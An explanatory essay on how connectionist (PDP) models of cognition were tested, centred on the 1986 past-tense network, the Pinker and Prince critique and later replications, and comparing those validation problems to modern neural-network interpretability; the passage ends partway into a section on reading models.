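# How connectionist models of the mind were validated, and whether neural network interpretability repeats the same weaknesses

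## Two kinds of claim about neural networks

Connectionism is an approach to studying the mind that explains mental abilities, such as reading a word or remembering a face, by the joint activity of many simple connected units. It flourished in the 1980s and early 1990s under the name parallel distributed processing, or PDP. Psychologists built small networks, trained them on examples and offered them as accounts of what happens in people's minds. Today's language models and image recognisers descend from that work, and researchers in a field called interpretability now try to find out what happens inside them. Critics of PDP argued for years about what its evidence proved, and some of their arguments may apply to interpretability too.

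### How a network learns

Each unit in a network has a number, its activation, usually between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, which may be positive or negative. A unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and turns the sum into its activation by a fixed rule, for instance by switching on when the sum passes a threshold. The modeller decides what the units stand for. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, input units stand for traits such as "has hooves" or "has fangs", and output units stand for animals.

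Training sets the weights. The delta rule, a simple method of error correction, changes each weight after each example:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activation

Suppose that "has hooves" connects to "horse" with a weight of 0.2, that "has fangs" connects to it with a weight of 0.4, and that the output is the sum of the weighted inputs. The modeller presents a horse, so the hooves unit is at 1 and the fangs unit is at 0. The output is 0.2 and should be 1, an error of 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the hooves weight rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, to 0.6. The fangs weight does not change, because its unit was off. When the modeller next presents a horse, the output is 0.6 and the error has halved, although nobody has written down a rule about horses.

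Networks with only inputs and outputs cannot compute some functions, such as XOR, where the output should come on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so its threshold must be above zero. Either input alone must turn the output on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds it, and the output wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published results of this kind in 1969, and much of the funding for network research disappeared.

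A hidden unit, which sits between input and output, solves this problem. It comes on only when both inputs are on, and its strong negative weight to the output cancels the unwanted response. A designer can set these weights by hand, but training has to find them from examples that give correct values only for the output units. Hidden units, as Smolensky put it in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), are never "told" what their values should be. Backpropagation, the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made popular in 1986, calculates an error for each hidden unit. It multiplies the error at each output unit by the weight that links the hidden unit to that output, then sums the results, with an adjustment for the slope of each unit's activation curve. After training, the designer can read every weight and still not know what the hidden units do.

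### The PDP group and its aims

In December 1981 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton agreed to write a book on network models, which they expected to take about six months. The next month a discussion group began meeting at the University of California, San Diego, and attracted people trained in physics, mathematics, neuroscience, computer science and psychology. The book took four years and was published in two volumes as Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). The first volume covers the general framework, learning methods and mathematics. The second applies them to speech perception, reading, memory, amnesia and the way children learn English past tenses. The chapter on past tenses drew the most criticism.

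The group was arguing against the view that the mind is a symbol-processing computer. On this view, as Rogers and McClelland (2014) describe it in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, thinking consists of applying ordered rules to symbols, and the brain's hardware matters no more to psychology than a computer's wiring matters to someone reading a program. One of their examples of a problem for this view is the sentence "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", in which people take the binoculars as the means of seeing. In "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", people usually take the binoculars to belong to the birdwatcher. The two sentences have the same form, so knowledge about birds must be shaping the grammatical analysis. A network in which many sources of information act on one another at once seemed a natural way to capture this.

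Rumelhart and McClelland hoped for "computationally sufficient and psychologically accurate" accounts of cognition, meaning that a network must be able to do a task and must do it the way people do. They expected the approach to be judged by what it would add in particular areas of psychology, not by general arguments.

A network alone is not a theory, however. McClelland, in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science* (2009), describes models as ways to explore ideas, which must simplify a process rather than capture it fully. Goldsmith (1998) similarly argued, in a debate over connectionist explanation, that scientists, not models, put forward theories. So the builders of a PDP network have to say which of its properties they attribute to people and which are there for convenience, since either kind can help the model succeed. How they code words or sounds as patterns of activation can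 also help it succeed, and Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, note that these codes are often already somewhat abstract.

### When the network is the thing to explain

Interpretability researchers start with a trained network, which is where a PDP modeller would have finished, and propose an explanation of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines the mechanistic branch of the field by its search for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, as opposed to correlations between inputs and outputs. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide the work into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. In semantic interpretation, researchers try to identify what a network represents, for example whether some pattern of activity stands for a part of speech. In algorithmic interpretation, they try to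 identify the operations the network carries out on its representations, and they typically produce a circuit, a small subset of components that supposedly carries out one behaviour.

In PDP research, then, the network is the explanation and people are the target. In interpretability the network is the target, and the explanation is something further, such as a diagram, a label or a short program. (The same network can play both parts. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, treats modern networks as candidate models of human thought, and regards it as an open question whether their mechanisms resemble ours.)

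The change of target brings a great practical advantage. A psychologist cannot read off the strength of every synapse in a reader's brain, run the same reader twice from an identical state, or take out one component and put it back. An interpretability researcher can do all of this to a network, as often as the computing budget allows. That should remove several weaknesses of the older work:

- Data need not be scarce. PDP modellers relied on experiments with volunteers and on the few patients whose injuries happened to be informative.
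- Damage can be exact and reversible, where a stroke is neither.
- Nobody has to argue that the units resemble neurons, because the explanation is about those very units.

Other weaknesses do not depend on access. If several explanations fit all the measurements, more measurements of the same kind will not help researchers choose between them. Researchers still have to decide what a pattern of activity means. An explanation that holds on a hundred chosen inputs may fail on others.

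Excess flexibility is a concern in both fields. Thomas and McClelland report the objection that connectionist models have so many free parameters that their match to human data should count for less. Davies and Khakzar report a similar concern about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity. A probe with enough capacity can memorise its task regardless of which network it is applied to. Because the excess capacity is in the probe, full access to the network does not reduce it.

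### Four claims that evidence might support

"The model is right" can mean at least four things, and much confusion in both fields comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Claim | For a PDP model of people | For an explanation of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The network can do the task | The proposed mechanism can do the task |
| Behavioural fit | It gives the answers and errors that people give | It gives the outputs that the network gives |
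| Shared mechanism | It reaches them in the way people do | The network really does reach them in this way |
| No equal rival | No other model accounts for people as well | No other explanation accounts for the network as well |

The exactly-one task shows how much these two kinds of claim differ. The network described earlier has one hidden unit, which turns on when both inputs are on and cancels the output. A different network has two hidden units. One turns on when only the first input is on, the other when only the second is, and either is enough to switch on the output. Both networks give the correct output for all four possible inputs, so the behavioural fit between them is perfect. They work differently, but an observer who saw only their inputs and outputs could not tell which was which.

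Damaging the networks could tell them apart. Removing the hidden unit from the first network makes it respond wrongly when both inputs are on. Removing one hidden unit from the second makes it miss one of the single inputs. This is why both fields rely so heavily on damage experiments. The test works here because there are only two candidate mechanisms and both are known in advance. Nobody has a full list of candidates for a real brain or a large language model, so the claim that no rival does as well is only as strong as people's efforts to build rivals. The claim can fail without any new measurements if somebody thinks of another mechanism that fits the results equally well.

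### Which level does a network model describe?

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full understanding of any information-processing machine needs three levels of description. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine codes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementational level describes how hardware carries out those steps. For the exactly-one task, the two networks share a computational description but use different algorithms, and either algorithm could run on a chip or in nerve cells.

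In 1985, psychologists disputed which level of explanation PDP models belong to. McClelland and Rumelhart had proposed that memory stores each item as a pattern spread across many units rather than in a place of its own. Donald Broadbent replied in *A question of levels* (1985). According to *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985), he granted that memory is probably distributed in this way but thought psychological evidence irrelevant to the point, because distribution was a matter of implementation and psychology was properly concerned with the computational level. He added that a system with localised storage can compute anything a distributed one can.

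Rumelhart and McClelland answered that he had left out the middle level, that of the algorithm, which most psychological theories describe. Psychologists want to know how long a process takes, which problems are hard and how noise degrades performance, and the answers depend on the algorithm. For example, two sorting programs can return identical lists while the running time of one grows much faster with the length of the list. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that two models can compute the same things without being equivalent as psychological theories. They also argued that equal predictions do not make one model a mere implementation of another, since the two may be rival accounts that happen to agree so far.

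This seems right as a reply to Broadbent, but it means that a claim about the algorithm needs evidence about the algorithm, and a match in final answers is not enough. Rumelhart and McClelland also conceded that distributed and localist models would be hard to tell apart by experiment, especially if the localist model stored both individual examples and a general prototype. They had a good case that their model competed with the others, but this did not show that it was better.

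Another of Rumelhart and McClelland's arguments bears directly on interpretability. Some colleagues had compared PDP models to assembly code, the low-level instructions close to a computer's hardware, and asked why anyone would use them when they could describe the same thing more simply in a high-level language. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two descriptions are guaranteed to match exactly only if someone wrote the high-level program first and then compiled it. If the program was written at the low level, a high-level description may be only an approximation.

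Interpretability researchers often describe their work as reverse engineering, like recovering the source code of a compiled program, and Davies and Khakzar quote a definition to that effect. But training adjusts a network's weights directly, without any source code, so there may be no short program that matches the network exactly. If there isn't, researchers have to say how much error they will accept. Davies and Khakzar also apply Marr's levels to trained networks. They observe that without interpretation the middle level is trivial, because the representations are just lists of numbers and the algorithm is just the network's own arithmetic.

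### Earlier comparisons between the two fields

Davies and Khakzar draw their main parallel with an earlier episode, psychology's shift in the 1960s from behaviourism, which studied only stimulus and response, to the study of mental representations. They compare methods that explain an output by identifying the important parts of the input to behaviourism, and mechanistic work to the cognitive revolution that followed. They regard the two approaches as complementary. The parallel explains why researchers want to look inside a network, but it offers less guidance on how to check that they have interpreted what they find correctly, which was the difficulty with the PDP models.

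In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from connectionism and computational neuroscience. His examples include the idea of representations spread over many units, and causal interventions, which neuroscientists had long made by cooling or burning tissue.

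Readers disputed this in the comments under *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. One with a background in neuroscience thought some of the parallels were shallow, because scientists in nearly every field turn things up or down to see what happens. Another complained that the post left out research on explainable machine learning from outside the mechanistic community. This reader also claimed, without demonstrating it, that mechanistic methods keep failing at the same points as the older explanation methods that the new label was meant to set them apart from.

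Sharkey gives one example of interpretability researchers learning late what neuroscientists already knew. Around 2016 to 2018, the researchers found single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which threw their programme into what he calls a crisis. Neuroscientists already called this mixed selectivity and had observed it since perhaps 1998. Even so, Sharkey doubts that knowing the older fields better would have saved a huge amount of time.

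## Learning the past tense as children do

The PDP group's most disputed model learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses. A lookup table could do this too, but the network's builders offered it as an account of people because it made the mistakes that children make, at a similar point in learning.

### Why children's errors suggested a rule

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), describe three stages in how children acquire the past tense. At first a child uses a few common past tenses correctly, most of them irregular, such as "came", "took" and "went". Then the child learns more verbs, many of them regular, such as "wiped" and "pulled", and starts making mistakes on verbs they used to get right, saying "comed" or "camed" for "came". In the last stage the child says "came" again and continues to add "-ed" to unfamiliar verbs. Accuracy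 on irregular verbs therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the child gets older. The stages overlap considerably. A child in the middle stage may use "came", "comed" and "camed" in the same conversation, and the errors take years to fade.

Imitation cannot explain "comed", because adults do not say it. Jean Berko had shown in 1958 that children who learned an invented verb, "rick", tended to say "ricked" for the past. Many psychologists concluded that children discover a rule, "add -ed", and apply it too widely until they have firmly learned the exceptions. On one version of this view, the mind stores the rule explicitly, though speakers cannot put it into words. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a mechanism can behave as if it followed the rule without containing the rule anywhere. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing on one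 another.

### How the network formed a past tense

A network with a fixed number of units needs a way to represent words of different lengths. Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#, where # marks the edge of the word. There are over 40,000 possible triples, too many for the computers of the time, so they described each sound by a few phonetic features instead. For example, consonants like k and m are "interrupted" because they block the flow of air through the mouth. One unit might stand for "interrupted consonant, then vowel, then interrupted consonant", and that unit is on for both "came" and "dip". Each triple turns on 16 units.

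Of the 1,210 possible feature triples they kept 460. One set of 460 units coded the verb's base form and another set of 460 coded its past tense. They also blurred the input by switching on many units that nearly matched the word, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar ones. (An early network model of reading aloud reused this coding.)

Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, which makes 460 × 460 = 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. There were no hidden units, so any combination of features that mattered had to be in the coding already. Each output unit added up its weighted inputs and came on with a certain probability:

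probability of coming on = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net input − threshold) / T))

The constant T sets how random the response is. A unit nearly always turns on when its input is far above its threshold, and turns on about half the time when its input is close to the threshold.

The learning rule was a coarse version of the delta rule. After each verb, the program compared every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the program added 1 to the weight from each active input unit and lowered the unit's threshold by 1. If a unit was on when it should have been off, the program subtracted 1 from those weights and raised the threshold by 1. If a unit was correct, the program left its weights and threshold unchanged.

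This is enough to produce something like a rule. When the network trains on "walk", the input units for a final voiceless consonant are active and the output units for a final t should be, so training strengthens the connections between them. Training on "look" strengthens many of the same connections. "Rick" activates the same input units, so the network tends to add a t, the sound at the end of "ricked". But "come" also shares features with regular verbs, and these push the output towards "comed". Only further training on "come" itself can build up weights that cancel this effect.

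Rumelhart and McClelland demonstrated this competition in a small network with eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern had three active units: one from units 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to keep the first two and swap 7 for 8, or 8 for 7. One of the 18 patterns was an exception, because 1-4-7 had to stay 1-4-7. They first trained the network 20 times on this exception and a single regular pattern, after which it got each output unit right close to 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns, so 17 of the 18 patterns in every round strengthened the swap. After ten rounds the network was swapping the 7 in the exception as well. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but by 500 rounds it was nearly always right.

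### The U-shaped curve

For the full model, Rumelhart and McClelland took 506 verbs from a frequency count of written English. The 10 most frequent were all irregular except "look" and "live". They put the next 410 in a medium-frequency group and kept the 86 rarest for testing. In each round of training, they trained the network once on every verb in the current set.

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–200 |
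|---|---|---|
| Verbs in training | 10 | 420 |
| Regular | 2 (20%) | 336 (80%) |
| Irregular | 8 (80%) | 84 (20%) |

During the first ten rounds of training, accuracy on the regular and irregular verbs rose together. When the other 410 verbs were added, accuracy fell on the eight common irregular verbs but not on the common regular ones.

To identify the network's errors, Rumelhart and McClelland gave a separate decoding program a short list of candidate answers, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". The program scored each candidate by how many of the active output features it accounted for. From about round 11 to round 30, the two "-ed" errors together scored higher than the correct form. After that, the correct form scored higher again, and by round 200 the network made almost no errors on its 420 verbs. The network went through the same three stages as children, with no rule and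 no separate store of exceptions.

The match extended to other facts about children:

- Preschoolers often leave a verb unchanged if it already ends in t or d. The network gave more unchanged responses to these verbs too.
- Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had found that preschoolers regularise verbs like "blow" more often than verbs like "feel" or "catch". Early in the second phase, the network ranked the types of verb in a similar order.
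- Errors like "wented" become more common relative to errors like "goed" as children get older. In the network, too, the first kind gained on the second.

Unlike the three-stage curve, these other patterns had not guided the design of the simulation, so they deserve more weight. Rumelhart and McClelland also drew new predictions from the model. For example, speakers should sometimes double the ending of a regular verb, as in "dripted" for "dripped", most often when the verb ends in p or k.

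### Verbs outside the training set

For the 86 test verbs, Rumelhart and McClelland stopped learning and used the decoding program to build answers from the active features, which took 28 hours of computing. Until then, they had used short lists of candidates because they estimated that building answers throughout training would have taken more than three years.

The network set over 90% of the output features correctly, and almost 85% for the irregular verbs. These scores make it look better than it was, since guessing gives 50% and a word with a few wrong features is still the wrong word. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore also looked at whole words, counting any answer with a strength of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 72 regular verbs divided as follows:

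| Answers above the threshold | Regular verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland reported that the correct form passed the threshold for 60 of the 66 verbs that got any answer. *On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988) counted 24 failures out of 72 from the same results. Both counts are correct, but the second is closer to measuring what a speaker has to do, which is to say one word. Some errors were unlike anything people say, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured", and the network gave no answer for "jump" or "soak".

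The model did better on the 14 irregular verbs than it may seem. Most of its answers were forms like "digged" and "catched", which are reasonable guesses for someone who doesn't know the verb. It also sometimes found the irregular pattern, producing "wept" alongside "weeped" and "clung" alongside "clinged".

Rumelhart and McClelland defended their network by noting that Berko's kindergarten and first-grade children had given the regular past tense for only 51% of her invented verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that children grow into adults who can always produce the past tense of "soak". By the end of training, the network had seen each of 336 regular verbs at least 190 times. Rumelhart and McClelland themselves had treated this stage as close to adult performance, so the comparison with young children does little to help their case.

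### What Pinker and Prince accepted and rejected

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince called the model a "tour de force". It ran and made definite predictions without a theorist adjusting it along the way. Rumelhart and McClelland had committed to a particular mechanism and tested it on facts other than the one that inspired it. Pinker and Prince thought the study of language development would advance faster if all its theories met these standards.

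They nevertheless concluded that the model was wrong about people. Apart from its errors on new verbs, they objected that:

- It cannot tell some words apart. The Australian language Oykangand has "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight. Both break down into the same set of sound triples.
- It misses similarities between words. "Slit" and "silt" have no sound triples in common, though they contain the same sounds and languages often change one kind of word into the other.
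- It knows words only by their sound. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so it has to give them the same past tense, but people say "rang" and "wrung".
- It can easily learn patterns that no human language has.
- It has no way to represent "any verb stem". A speaker with a rule can add "-ed" to a verb however odd it sounds, whereas the network depends on overlap with the features of verbs it has already met.

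Some of these failures come from the coding, and a better code could fix them. Pinker and Prince traced the last one to the connectionist approach itself. They thought a network could overcome it only by copying the symbolic theories it was meant to replace.

### The training schedule

Pinker and Prince's most damaging objection was that the U-shaped curve came directly from a change in the training data. The network began to over-regularise in round 11, exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training rose from 2 in 10 to 336 in 420. Until then, the "-ed" pattern had appeared in only two verbs and was hardly more common than any other. Given the right sequence of inputs, the same network could produce almost any curve. If a modeller added many irregular verbs instead, for example, it could start by over-regularising and then become accurate on irregular verbs.

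An obvious control would have been to train the network on a constant mix of verbs and see whether accuracy still dipped. Rumelhart and McClelland took their results from one long run, so they did not have this comparison.

Rumelhart and McClelland had a reason for the schedule. They supposed that a child can learn a verb's past tense only after mastering its present tense. Children learn common verbs first, and these tend to be irregular. Their vocabulary then grows explosively, adding many rarer verbs, which are mostly regular. Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that their schedule exaggerated how sudden this change is, but thought it might be roughly right on a scale of years. The schedule was therefore part of their theory, and others could check it against how children learn.

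Pinker and Prince checked whether the share of children's verbs that are regular rises before they begin to over-regularise. They used records of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development, and of a fourth child at the one-word stage. About half of the children's verbs were regular throughout, with no rise before over-regularisation began. A burst of new vocabulary did not always come first either. While Eve was over-regularising, 43% of the verbs in her parents' speech were regular.

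The mismatch is larger if repetitions are counted. In the model's second phase, each round contained four regular verbs for every irregular one. In the adult speech that Eve heard, irregular verbs occurred three times as often as regular ones, because people say "went" and "got" so frequently. Rumelhart and McClelland could reply that learners may generalise from how many different verbs show a pattern, regardless of how often each occurs, and there is psychological evidence for this. But by that count, about half the verbs in the children's vocabularies were regular, which is far from the jump from 20% to 80% in the model's training.

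Plurals raise a further difficulty. Of the 25 most frequent concrete nouns that have plurals, only 4 have irregular ones, so children never go through a period in which irregular plurals dominate. They still show the same sequence, using correct irregular forms before overregularized ones. Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at age two years and four months, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months.

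Pinker and Prince suggested that the dip begins when children work out that pairs like "come" and "came" are forms of the same verb. Before that, a child can repeat "came" as a separate word, but has no pairs in which to find a pattern. The model could not be used to test this idea, because its trainers gave it the verb forms already paired.

### Which parts of the model deserved the credit

Pinker and Prince complained that even where the network matched children, Rumelhart and McClelland had compared only its overall behaviour with the children's. They had not tried to work out how much of the match was due to essential features of the model rather than accidental ones, or to features peculiar to networks rather than those any equally explicit theory would share. A good match might be due to learning in a network, to the way the modellers had coded the words, or to the set of verbs they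 had chosen.

Bybee and Slobin had divided the irregular verbs that change their vowel into six classes. Pinker and Prince measured how closely the network's order of difficulty for these classes agreed with the children's, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.77 for training rounds 11 to 15, 0.31 for rounds 16 to 20, and 0.14 for rounds 21 to 30. The children's data covered three and a half years of development, but the good fit lasted for less than 3% of the training run, and Rumelhart and McClelland had picked out that period after seeing the results.

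Pinker and Prince then tried a much simpler predictor. They counted how many irregular verbs in the training set showed each vowel change and ranked the classes by the average count, which gave a correlation of 0.71. With only six classes, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to move the correlation from 0.71 to 0.77. So the frequency of the vowel changes may explain much of the match, and a theory with rules could use those frequencies just as well.

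Pinker and Prince found similar uncertainty about the verbs ending in t and d. The network might leave "hit" unchanged because many irregular verbs with that ending do not change, or because "hit" already resembles a regular past tense. The network's coding of words may also have contributed, since it does not record where in a word a feature occurs and can therefore confuse the end of the verb with an added ending. These explanations predict much the same errors in English, so Pinker and Prince proposed tests on other word endings to separate them. It was also unclear whether the network would ever produce errors like "ated", because their average strength never exceeded 0.15, below the 0.2 that Rumelhart and McClelland required of an answer in their own test.

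Pinker and Prince, however, had only sketched a rule-based model of the past tense, and they admitted that no such model was explicit enough to compare with the network. Counting vowel changes can predict which verbs are hard, but it is not a model that learns to produce them. Pinker and Prince's analysis showed that several of the network's successes did not favour networks over rules, but it did not show whether a complete rule-based model would match children any better.

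### The curve in later networks

In 1991, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman addressed the problem with the training schedule by avoiding any sudden change in the mix of verbs. Their networks had hidden units and learned artificial verbs of exactly three sounds each, with a small set of invented past-tense patterns. The networks switched back and forth between correct and over-regularised forms of individual irregular verbs, at different times for different verbs. They called this a "micro" U-shape and argued that it described children better than a single dip affecting all irregular verbs at once.

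*Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), by Gary Marcus and colleagues, examined 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. The median rate of over-regularisation was only 2.5%. Part of the U-shape was real, because the children used correct forms for a period before making their first errors. But their errors never outnumbered their correct forms, whereas the network's had between rounds 11 and 30. The errors also didn't become more common when regular verbs made up more of the children's vocabulary or of their parents' speech. These findings extended Pinker and Prince's objection from a few children to a much larger group, and meant that the dip in the 1986 curve was too deep and its explanation was wrong.

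A modern network trained on real English verbs also failed to reproduce the large dip. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) used an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. One network reads the verb's sounds in order, and another produces the past tense one sound at a time. This design needs no feature triples, so "slit" and "silt" are no longer a problem. The mix of verbs stayed the same throughout training. Kirov and Cotterell saw no clear overall U, but the network's output for some verbs oscillated. For "cling", it produced "clinged" in round 5, "clung" in round 11, "clinged" in round 14 and "clung" in round 18.

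The network also removed most doubts about whether this kind of system can do the task. It got 99.8% of its training verbs right, and 98.9% of the regular verbs in a separate test set. Kirov and Cotterell compare their results with a figure of 67% for the 1986 model, which corresponds to the 48 of 72 new regular verbs for which it gave only the correct form. On new regular verbs, accuracy therefore rose from 67% to 98.9%, though some of the improvement may be due to the larger training set, which contained over 3,000 verbs instead of 420.

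*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) provides direct evidence that a network can show a large dip without any change in its training schedule. The study replaced verbs with a problem simple enough to measure exactly. A network with two hidden layers had to learn a smooth wave, except in one short stretch where the correct value was 0.8 above the wave. An answer on the wave in that stretch was the equivalent of "comed". About 15% of the examples came from this stretch throughout training. Averaged over 20 runs from different random starts, the network's answers there first rose to about 0.65 above the wave, then sank to 0.43, and finally approached 0.8.

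This refutes the strongest form of the schedule objection, that networks over-regularise only when the modeller changes the mix, but it does not show that the 1986 explanation of children's errors was right. The dip was deepest when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples, and it almost disappeared at 40%. Sabatelli also tried three other regular curves in place of the wave, and one of them produced practically no dip. About half of children's verbs are irregular, but they follow many different patterns, each of them rare. The total share of irregular verbs might suggest that children should hardly over-regularise at all, while the small share following each pattern would suggest that they should. Sabatelli's problem has only one kind of exception, so it cannot show which share is the right one to compare.

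### Invented verbs and random starts

Once networks could produce nearly all real past tenses correctly, researchers needed a harder test of whether the networks formed them as people do. In 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked English speakers for the past tenses of several dozen invented verbs. For "rife", a speaker might say "rifed" or, by analogy with "drive", "rofe". A model's preferences can be compared with the proportion of people who choose each form. Albright and Hayes had also written a program that learns many explicit rules and gives each a confidence score.

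Kirov and Cotterell reported that their network matched the human preferences better than this program did. The network's rank correlations with those preferences were 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the program. The network's figures came from a single trained model.

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, tested how much the random starting weights of such networks mattered. They trained 20 copies of the design, ten on each of two lists of verbs. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but on the invented verbs their correlations with human preferences ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's results were at the high end of what Corkery and colleagues obtained.

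The measure could have caused part of the instability. The networks usually gave more than 98% of the probability to one answer, so tiny differences in the remaining probability could reorder the verbs. Corkery and colleagues therefore tried a different measure, the share of verbs whose plausible past tenses were all among a network's top five answers. That share still varied from 29% to 47%.

Perhaps each training run is like one speaker, so only the average of many runs should match the average of a group of people. Corkery and colleagues tested this by training 50 networks and pooling their answers. The correlation with human data was 0.45 for regular forms, higher than the average for single networks, but only 0.19 for irregular forms. Albright and Hayes's older rule program performed best in six of eight comparisons, which used different human data and different statistics.

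Training for less time did not solve the problem. The networks agreed with people best on invented verbs such as "rife" after 10 of their 100 rounds of training, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50. But at that point they got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right, far fewer than an adult would.

Rumelhart and McClelland's single run leaves a similar uncertainty. Their weights started at zero rather than at random values, but the output units responded partly at random throughout training, so we cannot tell from one run how much the fit to children would have varied. In interpretability, other runs do not count against a researcher's explanation of one trained network, because it is a claim about that network only. They do matter if the researcher goes on to say how networks of that design generally work.

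Tests of newer designs have not settled the matter. *How do we get there?* (2022) tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on the same invented verbs. Depending on their settings, some gave responses that correlated with people's at over 0.7, while others correlated negatively. Even the best of them matched people only weakly on irregular forms. If a modeller can choose among settings after seeing such results, a high correlation for one setting is weak evidence that people work in the same way as the model.

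Even a network that matched adults would not explain how children learn from so little. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) puts a two-year-old's vocabulary at 500 words at most and a three-year-old's at just over 1,000, yet children use the regular past tense productively by the age of three. The 1986 network's 420 verbs were closer to a child's vocabulary than the thousands used since. Young children also extend irregular patterns to new verbs much less often than the networks do. Only 1 of the 86 children in Berko's study gave "glang" as the past tense of "gling".

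Researchers have since found a similar gap in Spanish, where some verbs use a special stem in certain forms, such as "pongo" ("I put") from "poner". *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested networks with different designs and different shares of these verbs in their training data. The networks learned the pattern, but none extended it to new verbs the way Spanish speakers did.

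## Reading words aloud

English spelling poses much the same problem as the past tense. Most words follow a pattern, so "gave", "save" and "cave" rhyme, but "have" does not. A reader has to get the exceptions right and also pronounce an unfamiliar string such as "mave". Psychologists had measured reading in far more detail than children's use of verbs, often to within a few thousandths of a second, so researchers could test a network that read aloud more strictly than they had tested the past-tense model.

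### Two routes or one

The standard theory in the 1980s, the dual-route account, held that readers have two routes from print to sound. They can look up the whole word in a mental store, or they can apply rules that link letters to sounds, such as "ee" to the vowel in "keep". They need the rules to pronounce a made-up word like "mave", which isn't in the store. The rules would make "have" rhyme with "gave", so readers have to look that word up. They slow down when the two routes give conflicting answers. Some patients with brain damage seemed to have lost one route and kept the other.

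Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, proposed that one network could do both jobs with no word store and no rules. Their network had 400 units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sound. The sound units used the feature triples from the past-tense model, and the spelling units used triples of letters. Each spelling unit had a random list of ten possible first, ten middle and ten last letters, and it came on if the word contained any of the 1,000 triples these could form. Their wider theory also included the meaning and context of words, but they left both out of the program.

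Seidenberg and McClelland trained the network by backpropagation on 2,897 one-syllable words. In each round of training, a word's chance of appearing rose with the logarithm of its frequency in print. Over 250 rounds, "the" came up about 230 times and the rarest words about 14 times. "The" is more than 69,000 times as common in print as "rake", but the network saw it only about ten times as often. Sampling words in proportion to their actual frequency would have required about 5 million trials instead of 150,000, and several months of computing. They also argued that beginning readers meet a narrower range of frequencies than adults do.

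### How an error became a reading time

The network worked out the sound of every word in a single pass, so it took equally long over all of them. To compare it with people, Seidenberg and McClelland used its error instead:

error score = sum over all sound units of (correct activation − actual activation)²

They assumed that in a more realistic model, activation would build up gradually, and a clean pattern would trigger speech sooner than a noisy one. In most of their comparisons, people's reading time in milliseconds was about ten times the error score plus a constant of 500 to 600. Calculating the score requires the correct answer, so the modeller can measure it from outside but a reader could not use it.

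Seidenberg and McClelland used the same score to determine which pronunciation the network had given. They compared its output with the correct pronunciation and with every alternative that differed by one sound. The correct one fitted best for all but 77 words. In 14 of the errors, the network gave an irregular word a regular pronunciation, such as pronouncing "plaid" like "played". In another 14 cases, the experimenters had entered the wrong pronunciation for training. The network still produced the correct pronunciation in five of these cases. For example, it ended "jays" with a z sound because it had learned from words like "days".

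### Frequency and consistency

Skilled readers name common words faster than rare ones. They are also slower on exceptions than on regular words, but mainly when the words are rare. In an experiment that Seidenberg published in 1985, the average times in milliseconds were:

| | Regular | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 540 (e.g. "nine") | 541 (e.g. "lose") |
| Rare words | 556 (e.g. "mode") | 583 (e.g. "deaf") |

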